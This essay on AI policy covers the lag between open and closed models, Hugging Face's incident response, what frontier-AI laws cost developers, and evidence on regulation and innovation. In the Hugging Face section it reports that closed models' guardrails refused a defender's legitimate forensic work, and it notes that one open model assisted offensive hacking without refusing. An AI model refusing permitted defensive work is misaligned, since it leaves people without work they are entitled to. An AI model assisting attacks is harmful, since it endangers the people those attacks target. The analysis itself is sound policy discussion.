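Epoch's four-month estimate of the gap between open and closed models is probably too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more closely to the public ones. Developers of closed models also sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

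It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The lag on cyber fell from between 6 and 10 months in 2025, while Epoch's general figure rose slightly, from 3 months to 4. These are different tests, so both trends could be real.

A lag of a few months also doesn't mean open models will keep catching up on schedule. The institute recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. At the current lag, open models would match them between August and November, but the institute warned against assuming this. The Decoder reported that in a later joint test by the institute and its American counterpart, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 also helped with offensive hacking without refusing, so its safeguards offered no protection in an area where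 its ability was growing.

### The Hugging Face defence

Supporters of open weights can cite a case in which a defender needed an open-weight model. After the July attack, Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It tried leading closed models first, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the guardrails couldn't tell "an incident responder from an attacker". The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The attacker's data, including the stolen credentials in it, never left the company's systems.

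Hugging Face says a monitoring system that uses language models, which it doesn't name, raised the alarm about the attack. The company then used the open model GLM-5.2 for the forensic work. Fortune (2026) and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) gave GLM-5.2 too much credit by reporting that Hugging Face used it to detect the attack.

The case shows that open models can help defenders as well as attackers. It also shows that guardrails on closed models can block defenders, a harm that tests of refusals will miss because they count such a block as a success. White House adviser David Sacks went further, arguing that there was no reason to stop American models from doing tasks that Chinese ones do without trouble, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Hugging Face was more cautious, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising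 companies to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines.

One incident can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights overall. Nobody has counted the attackers who used GLM-5.2 in the same month, and its ability to handle attack code without refusing would be just as useful to them as it was to Hugging Face. The benefit to the company was also limited, since without an open model it would probably have finished the same work some days later or found a provider willing to lift the block.

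If closed developers gave verified security teams access without the usual guardrails, defenders would need open models less. But arranging that access during an attack would take time, and a company under attack would still have to send its stolen credentials to an outside supplier. Hugging Face wanted a model that would do the work and that it could run privately, and only the need to run it privately clearly favours open weights.

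### What defenders can do with a few months

The UK AI Security Institute describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders with the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

A few months is enough only if people install the fixes quickly. Suppose security teams take two months to find and repair the flaws that a new closed model can detect, and hospitals take another three to install the repairs. If open models catch up with the closed one in four months, the hospitals are exposed for a month, whereas a seven-month lag lets them finish two months early. The process starts again with the next closed model, and some old equipment will never get the repairs.

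Defenders can't use this time if a closed model's guardrails block their work, which was the problem Hugging Face ran into. Some attackers will get past a closed model's safeguards, so they may not wait for an open one. In biology, the delay is far too short if Amodei is right that defences take years.

The lag also gives governments some warning. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, officials can expect an open model with similar abilities some months later, which partly answers NTIA's worry that the evidence would come too late. NTIA recommended tracking the lag, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. But lawmakers could hardly write a new law in that time. SB 1047 took more than seven months to go from first draft to veto. To act on the warning, a government would need to already have a testing requirement and some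 power to delay a release.

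## What compliance would cost a developer

A testing requirement and a power to delay release would both cost developers money, but one could cost many times more than the other. Opponents tend to use "burden" for every kind of cost: direct spending on staff, tests, auditors and lawyers; income lost while a finished model waits for release; the cost of not knowing what the law requires; and liability, meaning expected fines and damages.

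| Rule | Main cost | How the cost arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan and model reports | Direct spending | Staff write them and lawyers check them, but release can go ahead the same day |
| Incident reports | Direct spending, some legal uncertainty | Someone has to decide within days whether an event counts |
| Yearly audit | Direct spending | The auditor charges a fee and takes up staff time |
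| Verification that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Legal uncertainty | With no settled method, the developer can't predict the verdict |
| Duty of reasonable care | Liability and legal uncertainty | A court decides after the harm what care was reasonable |
| Approval before release | Delay | The model earns nothing until the agency decides |

The cost of complying with current state laws is mostly direct spending. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a developer publish its model report on the day of release, and accepts the "system card" that many developers already publish with a new model. The act imposes no waiting period and gives private citizens no right to sue.

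Vague drafting can make even a light duty expensive to meet. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then rewrote the act to match California's law. TechNet, a trade group, similarly complained that the audits in Illinois SB 315 would force private auditors into "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*).

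A compliance review can add to a developer's liability as well as its spending. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that a review may show that a company knew of a danger and did nothing, which could help someone prove negligence later.

### What the estimates count

The official analyses of SB 53 estimate the state's costs but not developers'. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the state's Justice Department expected to need about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. That estimate was for the July version of the bill, which required audits from 2030. The final bill dropped the audits and sent incident reports to a different agency, but the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) repeated the Justice Department's figures. It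 also quoted the bill's sponsors, who said, without giving figures, that SB 53 would put "no burden on smaller companies" and ask little of large ones beyond what they already did voluntarily.

New York makes large developers pay the regulator's costs in proportionate shares. California's Justice Department expected its own work to cost $2 million a year. If New York's office cost the same and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $400,000 a year. A stricter system would cost more. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected a proposed commission overseeing certain frontier companies to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, funded mostly by fees, assessments and penalties.

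The main published estimate of a developer's own costs under the RAISE Act comes from a critic. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) estimated that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $200 an hour, the highest figure comes to $562,000. But Rinehart got these numbers by asking chatbots to read the June 2025 version of the bill, which included regular outside audits and a ban on unreasonably risky releases, two provisions that are not in the final law.

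*How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S* describes an earlier use of the method, in which chatbots played the role of compliance officers. It concludes that official estimates are too low because the chatbots' estimates were higher. That doesn't follow, since chatbots have no experience running a compliance department. Rinehart also treats the wide spread of answers as a sign that the law's costs are unpredictable, but it may only mean that chatbots are bad at predicting them.

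Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. They apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and begin in January 2028. There seems to be no official estimate of what one will cost a developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* offers a loose guide, with "very high uncertainty":

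| Type of audit | What the auditor does | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Tests one system over weeks or a few months, relying heavily on the company's word | $300,000–$600,000 |
| Moderate | Spends months checking records, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's tests | $1 million or more |
| High or very high | Monitors the whole company continuously | Several million dollars a year |

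The Illinois audit has to establish whether a company follows its own plan, so the moderate level is probably the closest match. Besides paying the fee, the company needs managers to negotiate the terms, employees to sit for interviews, and lawyers to check which documents it hands over. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends audits, so its authors have some reason to make them sound affordable. But even several times the moderate price would be small for a company of this size.

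The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost for frontier models under the strictest rules then being negotiated. It counted extra staff for internal tests, an outside evaluation, technical documents and a quality management system (written procedures for checking a company's own work). For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the total was about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of an investment of roughly €2 billion. For a model trained with a hundredth of that compute, the share was 1.34%.

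The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and the way it calculated the percentages favors its case. It divided the cost of compliance for one model by the full price of the chips, although the developer can use the same chips to train later models. If only a tenth of the investment were attributed to that model, compliance would be about 0.7% of that share, which is still small. The bigger weakness is that the estimate predates both the final Act and the 2025 code of practice, which *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) describes as a tool for complying with the Act. No reliable public estimate of the code's cost appears to exist.

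### How a European estimate became €31 billion

The best-known cost figures for AI regulation are for "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, not frontier models. They come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which informed the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment. The first draft of the AI Act placed its main duties on high-risk systems, and the study estimated that compliance could add 17% to the cost of investing in one.

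The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the draft, used the Commission's material to reach a far larger total. Its analyst Benjamin Mueller said the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20%. The think tank's report, *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), said the estimate left out costs it couldn't quantify, such as discouraged investment in start-ups.

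The research institute behind the original study replied that critics had misused its 17% in two ways. CEPS (2021) explained that the figure applied only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed were 10% of the total, and only to companies that did none of the required work already. To see how much this matters, suppose European companies invest €10 billion in AI in a year:

| Method | Calculation | Cost |
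|---|---|---|
| Apply 17% to all AI | 17% × €10bn | €1.7bn |
| Apply it only to high-risk systems | 17% × 10% × €10bn | €170m |
| Also assume companies already do half the required work | 17% × 10% × 50% × €10bn | €85m |

In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Mueller answered that the debate depended on how many systems would count as high-risk. That was a fair point, since the law was uncertain, but the Commission expected at most 15% of systems to qualify, which would raise the second figure in this example only to €255 million. The headline total was sound only if nearly all AI turned out to be high-risk.

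His figure for small companies is easier to defend. He estimated that a typical small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000, much of it to set up a quality management system. Tech Monitor reported that an EU official called the claim false. Commission staff said that counting the quality system was "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had one. That may be true of established manufacturers, but a start-up might have to build one from nothing. The €400,000 is reasonable as a worst case, but not as the cost to a typical firm.

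Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, extended the calculation to profits. He assumed that an average small or medium-sized firm has €10 million in turnover and a 10% margin, so the cost of a quality system would take 40% of its €1 million profit. His arithmetic is right, but setting up the system is mostly a one-off expense, so profits would fall much less in later years.

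American opponents borrow figures from other laws too. Jordan Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, warned that small businesses in California would pay nearly $16,000 a year, though mainly because of privacy and cybersecurity rules. Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, again used chatbots to estimate that a bill on automated decisions would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over a decade. Neither figure measures what SB 53 costs a frontier developer.

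### A budget for a large developer

Suppose a developer has $1 billion in yearly revenue, releases two frontier models a year, and has to comply with the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The figures below are deliberately high assumptions. The testing cost is somewhat above The Future Society's estimate for a model at 10²⁶ operations, and the audit fee comes from *Frontier AI Auditing*.

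| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance staff | 10 people at $400,000 each, with overheads | $4m |
| Extra tests | Two models at $1.5m each | $3m |
| Audit | $1m fee and $500,000 of staff time | $1.5m |
| Outside lawyers | Fixed budget | $1m |
| Regulators' charges | A little above the New York example | $0.5m |
| **Total** | | **$10m** |

The total is 1% of revenue, though it would be 2% for a company just above the $500 million line. The true extra cost is probably lower, because developers already do much of this work. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by May 2025, before any American state required one. The three laws also share most of their requirements, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, so the second and third should add less cost than the first. But a safety framework needs more legal review once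 a false statement in it can bring a $1 million fine.

Suppose a rule delays one of the two models by a month. The company takes in about $83 million a month from its existing products, and the new model would add 30%. The delay therefore costs $25 million in revenue, two and a half times the yearly compliance budget. The lost profit is smaller, because running the model for customers takes expensive computing. If computing uses up half the revenue, the loss is $12.5 million, and a delay of about 24 days costs as much as a year of compliance. The company won't recover the loss if the next model arrives on schedule, because the delayed one will have had a month less on sale. It could lose more if customers sign up with a rival in the meantime.

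The gap between compliance spending and the revenue lost to a delay grows with the size of the company. A developer with $20 billion in revenue might spend $30 million a year on compliance, or 0.15%, because it doesn't need twenty times as many lawyers to write a safety plan. On the same assumptions as before, a month's delay would cost it $500 million in revenue.

Delay is a serious objection to an approval regime, or to any law that requires a months-long audit before each release. It is a weak objection to SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois SB 315, none of which makes a developer wait for an official or an auditor. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could also hold up a release, but only over an imminent catastrophic risk. A testing duty could delay a release by weeks if the tests start after the model is finished, but may cause no delay if they run while the developer is still finishing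 it.

The budget leaves out legal uncertainty and liability because no credible estimate of either seems to exist. Liability depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. If a catastrophe would cause $10 billion in damages, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 adds an expected cost of $1 million a year, and a chance of 1 in 100 adds $100 million. It is therefore awkward to argue both that catastrophic risk is negligible and that liability for it would be ruinous. Opponents can still say that defending even baseless lawsuits is expensive. That is true under a law that lets injured people sue, but it matters less under the New York and Illinois laws, which only the state's attorney general can enforce (Wilson Sonsini). California's law does let whistleblowers sue over retaliation. Unlike the other costs, liability shifts onto the developer a loss that someone else would otherwise have borne.

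### A small firm that adapts someone else's model

Suppose a firm with 20 employees and $3 million in revenue fine-tunes an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of its own data. By the usual rule of thumb, that takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The American threshold is more than two million times higher.

The firm's direct cost under the RAISE Act is zero. The final text defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations of their own, so the compute that went into the original model doesn't count toward the firm's total. Rinehart had objected that the June 2025 version extended to models built on top of covered ones, and the final text largely resolved that objection. California and Illinois use closely matching definitions. The FRONTIER Act's fuller duties apply only to developers with $1 billion of AI spending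 over three years, so they don't apply to the firm either. In Europe, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute.

A start-up that trains its own frontier model must publish a short report with each model even if its revenue is below $500 million, so the SB 53 sponsors' promise of "no burden" isn't quite right for it. New York's version of the report, which someone could write in a day, must include a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. The start-up must also report critical safety incidents, although the clause that sets New York's fines mentions only large developers.

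Rules on how models are used could cost the 20-person firm more than the frontier laws would. If it sold its fine-tuned model as hiring software in Europe, it could face the high-risk duties, and Mueller's worst case of €400,000 would be more than a tenth of its revenue. The frontier laws might also slightly raise the prices it pays for models. If the developer with the $10 million budget passed the full amount on to its customers, prices would rise by 1%, and a firm spending $200,000 a year on that developer's models would pay another $2,000.

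## Whether regulation reduces innovation

Many opponents of regulation think the products that nobody builds because of a rule are a larger loss than the money spent on compliance, though they don't appear in a compliance budget. Their main example is Europe, which has strict digital laws and few leading technology companies. At a summit in early 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told the EU that its digital rules had left it "late to the race" in AI, as The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* recounts.

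The argument has four premises:

1. Obeying a rule costs firms money, or limits what they can earn from a new product.
2. Firms therefore innovate less.
3. Some of what they would have made is valuable, and nobody else makes it.
4. Rules for frontier developers would have much the same effect as the rules economists have studied.

"Innovation" has at least five meanings in this debate. The main studies concern the EU's privacy law (the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR), French labour law, and the EU's AI Act.

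| Meaning | What researchers count | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| New firms | Start-ups, or investment in them | Venture deals after GDPR |
| New products | Apps launched, devices approved | Apps after GDPR, medical devices after the AI Act |
| Patents | Applications filed | French firms, EU patents since 2018 |
| Capability at the frontier | The best performance of any model | No study discussed here |
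| Adoption | How many people and firms use a product | App use after GDPR, products withheld from Europe |

A rule can affect one of these without the others. If it leads a developer to keep a model out of Europe, fewer Europeans use AI but the model is just as capable.

### Apps after GDPR

GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, limits what firms may do with personal data and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen et al., 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Over a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47%.

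In one model, a developer launches an app if its expected revenue exceeds its development cost. GDPR raised the cost and lowered the revenue, partly by restricting targeted advertising. As a hypothetical example, an app that costs €4,000 to build and should earn €5,000 is worth launching, but not if compliance adds €2,000 to the cost.

Developers mostly can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so the loss wasn't limited to the least promising ones. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues estimated that the benefit consumers get from apps, beyond what they pay, would be 32% lower in the long run.

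It is less clear how much of this GDPR caused. The law covers any app with European users, wherever its developer is based, so there were few unaffected apps to compare against. *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022), a reply from researchers at Oxford, points out that Google had begun removing outdated apps in 2017 and that Apple's store saw no similar drop in the number available. It argues that, without a control group, the study probably overestimates how many apps left because of the law.

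This objection is stronger for the apps that left than for the drop in new apps, because launches also fell by half on Apple's store, which Google's removal of apps from its own store can't explain. But launches began falling on both stores before GDPR took effect. Janßen and colleagues think developers were anticipating the law, though a maturing market could have caused the same decline.

Their survey of 650 German developers gives more direct evidence. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business, so the true shares may be higher. GDPR probably reduced the number of new apps, but perhaps by much less than 47%.

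### Venture investment after GDPR

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) used a better comparison group. It measured how investment in European start-ups changed after GDPR, then subtracted the change elsewhere. If monthly deals fell from 100 to 90 in Europe while rising from 100 to 110 in the United States, the estimated effect would be a loss of 20 deals a month. This method assumes that investment in the two regions would have followed the same trend without the law.

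The estimated effect varies between versions of the study. ITIF (2018) reported 18% fewer deals, while AdExchanger, citing the published article, reported a 36% drop in investment. The Data Catalyst Institute, which had supported Wagman's work, reported 26.1% fewer monthly deals and 33.8% less money per deal. Together, those two figures would mean that total investment fell by about half (0.739 × 0.662 ≈ 0.49). All of these are short-run effects measured against other regions, so European investment itself did not necessarily fall by that much.

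The pattern of the losses supports GDPR as a cause. The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, found the largest effects among new, data-related and consumer businesses, which a privacy law would be expected to hurt most. A follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), found that American investors became less likely to lead European funding rounds or to invest alone.

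However, the method can count the same deal twice. If an investor backs an American start-up instead of a European one, Europe loses a deal and the United States gains one, so the gap grows by two. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) also shows that European investors cut back on both American and European start-ups after GDPR. The law covers American firms with European customers, but something else may have made European investors more cautious.

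### French firms with just under 50 employees

French labour law becomes much more demanding once a firm has 50 employees. Among other duties, the firm must set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used this threshold to isolate the effect of the rules. A firm with 49 employees is otherwise much like one with 51, so a sudden change in behaviour around the threshold probably comes from the law. They found that the share of firms with patents dropped sharply just below the threshold.

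The firms below the threshold might have been less ambitious, so Aghion and colleagues added a second test. They measured growth in foreign demand for the products each firm already exported, because the firm had not caused that growth. Firms usually patent more when demand grows, because a better product can reach more customers. Firms just below 50 employees increased their patenting much less, apparently because they didn't want to grow past the threshold.

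Aghion and colleagues used these results in a model of the whole economy and estimated that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce total innovation by 5.7%. That would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The finding about firms near the threshold relies on fewer assumptions than these estimates and is the best evidence here that a rule can reduce innovation.

The French rules reduced only incremental innovation. Firms that innovated despite them tended to aim for something more radical, since there was little point in growing just past the threshold. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) cites evidence that GDPR had the opposite effect, moving firms away from radical innovation and towards small improvements. There is therefore no general answer about which kind of innovation a new rule would reduce.

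### Other reasons for Europe's lag

European companies account for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest online platforms, and American companies for 73%. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, accepts that Europe is behind but blames four other things:

- The digital market is still fragmented between countries, so a start-up can't easily expand across the EU.
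- Capital markets are underdeveloped, so growing companies struggle to raise money.
- Harsh bankruptcy laws discourage people from taking risks.
- The EU does too little to attract skilled immigrants.

The shortage of capital matters especially in AI because training a frontier model is expensive. The European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) reports that AI now attracts nearly half of the world's venture funding.

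GDPR can't explain why Google and Amazon started in the United States, because both were already giants when it took effect in 2018. Critics reply that Europe had strict privacy law long before GDPR. Bradford quotes the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who thought that if the whole world had followed the EU's earlier privacy directive, "we might not have had Facebook, Gmail, or Amazon".

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) uses data from many countries and years to estimate how much regulation contributes to the gap between the EU and the United States in research spending as a share of GDP. It estimates that the strictness of regulation explains only about 2% of that gap. This supports Bradford's argument, although the figure depends on how well the paper measures strictness.

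A rule that accounts for little of the gap between the United States and Europe can still do serious damage. Suppose the United States has 100 promising AI start-ups and Europe has 20, and that Europe would have had 22 without a certain law. The law accounts for only 2.5% of the gap of 80 start-ups, but it has reduced the number in Europe by about 9%. Bradford's evidence shows that regulation is not the main reason for Europe's lag. This is enough to answer Vance, but it does not show that regulation is harmless.

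### Rules that encourage innovation

In 1991 the economist Michael Porter argued that tough environmental rules could encourage innovation. Meyers and de Streel distinguish three versions of his hypothesis. In the narrow version, rules change the direction of innovation without necessarily increasing it. In the weak version, they lead to some innovations that would not otherwise have happened. Both versions have reasonable support. Economists still disagree about the strong version, in which rules can make firms more productive overall.

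The clearest technology example for those who argue that regulation can help innovation is GSM, the European standard for mobile phones. The EU required networks to use it, while American companies promoted competing standards. Nokia and Ericsson could then sell the same equipment across Europe, and they became world leaders in the 1990s. A regulator that picks a standard too early could just as easily lock in a bad one.

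Meyers and de Streel think rules are most likely to help when they correct a market failure and firms have a realistic alternative to switch to. GDPR was supposed to create a European privacy technology industry, but they say it did not. Amazon and Microsoft supported their project, but so did several public regulators.

A duty to protect model weights fits the first condition, because developers have too little reason to prevent losses that fall on other people. It might well lead to better security software, just as a duty to contain test agents might lead to better ways of isolating them. Both would be innovations, but nobody has shown that such duties would also make frontier models improve faster.

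Rules might also increase adoption by making people trust the technology. A hospital can't easily check whether a model is safe, so it may be more willing to buy one that an independent auditor has examined. Europe's product safety marks have helped its makers of medical and industrial equipment in this way, according to Meyers and de Streel. There is little evidence of this effect for AI. Many millions of people began using chatbots before any frontier law existed, so ordinary users evidently don't need to trust regulation before they adopt AI. That trust may matter more to hospitals and banks.

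### Evidence from the AI Act

Tomić and Dragičević also analysed 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office and found no absolute decline in European patenting after GDPR, the AI Act or the EU's package of climate laws. The EU did better than the United States in AI patents. The AI Act passed only in 2024, so this is mostly evidence about how firms behaved while they waited for it. The EU was also spending heavily on technology at the time, including a €43 billion programme for computer chips.

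GDPR is a cleaner test because no such funding came with it. After GDPR, the number of privacy patents fell relative to other countries, although the number of high-quality ones rose. Patents are also a poor measure of progress in frontier AI, since AI companies often keep their training methods secret.

Research on particular industries has found little effect so far. Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, compared approvals and patents for AI medical devices before and after the EU announced the Act. They found no lasting, statistically significant change in either. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund paper, looked at share prices when the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Companies with a large European presence and fast-growing AI teams gained more than others, perhaps because investors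 expected their experience with European rules to be an advantage. This result indicates which companies might benefit from the Act but provides little evidence about its effect on innovation overall.

Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey that is less favourable to the EU. A third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% said they hadn't. Lawmakers may have wanted to stop some of those features. None of this research counts how many AI start-ups people founded, which fear of a coming law would probably affect first.

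Companies have also kept products out of Europe. Tomić and Dragičević mention complaints from Meta about releasing a multimodal model there (one that handles images as well as text), and from Apple about AI features for its devices. Neither dispute was mainly about the AI Act. Meta's was about training on Europeans' data, which GDPR governs, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Apple's features did not reach European iPhones until spring 2025, but the delay did not make the technology itself less advanced.

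In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The European Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards companies were meant to follow weren't ready. Before the delay took effect, Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) argued that postponement would give companies a clearer path to compliance but weaken the EU's influence over global standards.

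The postponement is good evidence that the EU set deadlines before companies could know how to meet them. It is weaker evidence about rules for frontier developers, because the EU did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

### What carries over to a few large developers

GDPR covered nearly every firm that handled Europeans' personal data, including people who made apps in their spare time. The American frontier laws place their main duties on a handful of companies. In the earlier budget example, compliance cost the developer about $5 million per model, which wouldn't stop a company from releasing a model that brought in an extra $300 million a year. GDPR also limited the advertising that many apps relied on, whereas publishing a safety plan doesn't reduce what customers will pay.

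The French result applies somewhat better, because state laws also have thresholds. But a developer with $490 million in revenue that could grow by 30% would gain $147 million in sales and face perhaps $10 million in compliance costs, so it would have little reason to stay below the $500 million threshold. A compute threshold is easier to avoid, because a developer can choose a slightly smaller training run. Most of the French loss came from firms that innovated less once they reached a certain size, as if they were paying a permanent tax on growth, whereas an AI developer's compliance costs become a smaller share of revenue as it grows.

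A frontier rule could also do more harm than GDPR did. Thousands of people make apps, and a lost app often has a good substitute. Only a few companies advance the frontier, so a rule that delayed each of them by two months would delay the whole field by about that much. The next leader may also be a small company. Meyers and de Streel note that few people saw OpenAI as a global technology leader before it released ChatGPT. Under the American laws, such a company would face only light duties until its revenue passed a threshold, but investors might worry that lawmakers would later lower it.

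None of these studies examined anything like an approval regime or a pause. Both could reduce innovation at the frontier by stopping work that a developer is ready to do, which is what supporters of a pause intend. The evidence suggests that requiring developers to publish plans and report incidents would have little effect on frontier capability. The GDPR studies are a better argument for keeping small firms exempt than for leaving the largest developers unregulated.

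### What a serious accident would do

Without rules, an accident could also slow innovation. OpenAI's partial training pause after the attack on Hugging Face was longer than any delay SB 53 requires.

Opponents of binding rules usually cite nuclear power as a precedent for regulation reducing innovation. Regulators tightened their rules after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and for decades American utilities started no new reactors that they went on to complete. But orders had already collapsed during the 1970s as costs rose and growth in electricity demand slowed, so the accident is blamed for more of the decline than it caused.

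Driverless cars are a closer comparison. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. The accident contributed to General Motors' decision to stop funding its robotaxis in late 2024, but Cruise's rival Waymo kept operating and expanded to more cities. An accident at one frontier AI developer might do more damage to the others, because they use similar methods and people could come to distrust them all.

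A safety rule would increase innovation overall if it prevented more expected delay than it caused. Suppose, as an invented example, that each year there is a 5% chance of an accident that would halt frontier development for two years, or 104 weeks. The expected loss is 5.2 weeks of progress a year. A rule that slowed developers by one week a year would be justified on innovation grounds alone if it cut the chance of an accident from 5% to below about 4%. If the chance were only 0.5% without the rule, the expected loss would be about half a week, and the rule would slow progress overall even if it prevented every accident.

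## Whether states, Congress or the executive should set the rules

Some opponents of the state laws object to differing state rules, but would accept a single rule even if it slowed developers a little. A chatbot is the same product in Ohio as in Oregon, but each state can attach its own duties to it. The developer then pays to comply with every version and has to follow the strictest where they differ, so one state's legislature ends up setting the rule for the whole country. On this view, Congress should set a single standard that displaces state law, which is called preemption. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter to Congress, asked for temporary preemption during work on "a durable national framework".

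### How far the frontier laws differ

The frontier laws do apply across state lines. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, each covers any frontier developer whose models people in that state can use. But they impose very similar duties. DLA Piper (2026) found few differences between the California and New York laws, and where the two differ, Illinois generally took the stricter version. The main differences, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), concern reporting deadlines, penalties for repeat violations, whistleblower protection and ownership filings.

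A developer can obey the California, New York and Illinois laws at once. If it reports every incident within New York's 72 hours, it also meets California's 15-day deadline, and nothing in California's law stops it from hiring the auditor that Illinois requires. The strictest state therefore sets the rule for the whole country, but a developer that follows that rule everywhere has one main set of duties rather than three. The other two laws mostly add paperwork and two more regulators who could fine it for the same mistake.

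The remaining complaint is that one state's legislators can set rules affecting people elsewhere, who can't vote them out. Illinois has under 4% of the country's people, but its legislators imposed a yearly audit on companies mostly headquartered in California. OpenAI seems comfortable with using state laws as a route to a national standard and calls this "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

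The similarity may not last, since New York's regulator can write further rules and other states could pass different laws. The developer in the earlier budget example has $1 billion in revenue and $10 million in compliance costs. If the other 47 states copied Illinois's law and accepted the same audit, each might add $100,000 in legal work, or $4.7 million in all. If each required a separate audit at $1.5 million, the extra cost would be $70.5 million a year, about 7% of revenue. The patchwork argument describes current laws poorly, but it is reasonable as a warning about what could happen if states require separate audits.

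The states have also left room for a federal standard. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that all three laws let companies meet at least some state duties by complying with an equivalent federal rule. Illinois bars its cities and counties from regulating AI, which prevents a local version of the patchwork that critics of state laws object to.

Matt Schruers, the chief executive of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), has a better example of conflicting laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he pointed to online safety rules that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. That is a real problem, but it has nothing to do with frontier developers.

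### What the count of 1,134 bills includes

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, based on a National Conference of State Legislatures list last updated on 10 July. The 131 include none of the three frontier laws, which all came later. Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. Illinois followed in 2026. If the two laws from late 2025 were the only additions to the list, they would make up 2 of 133.

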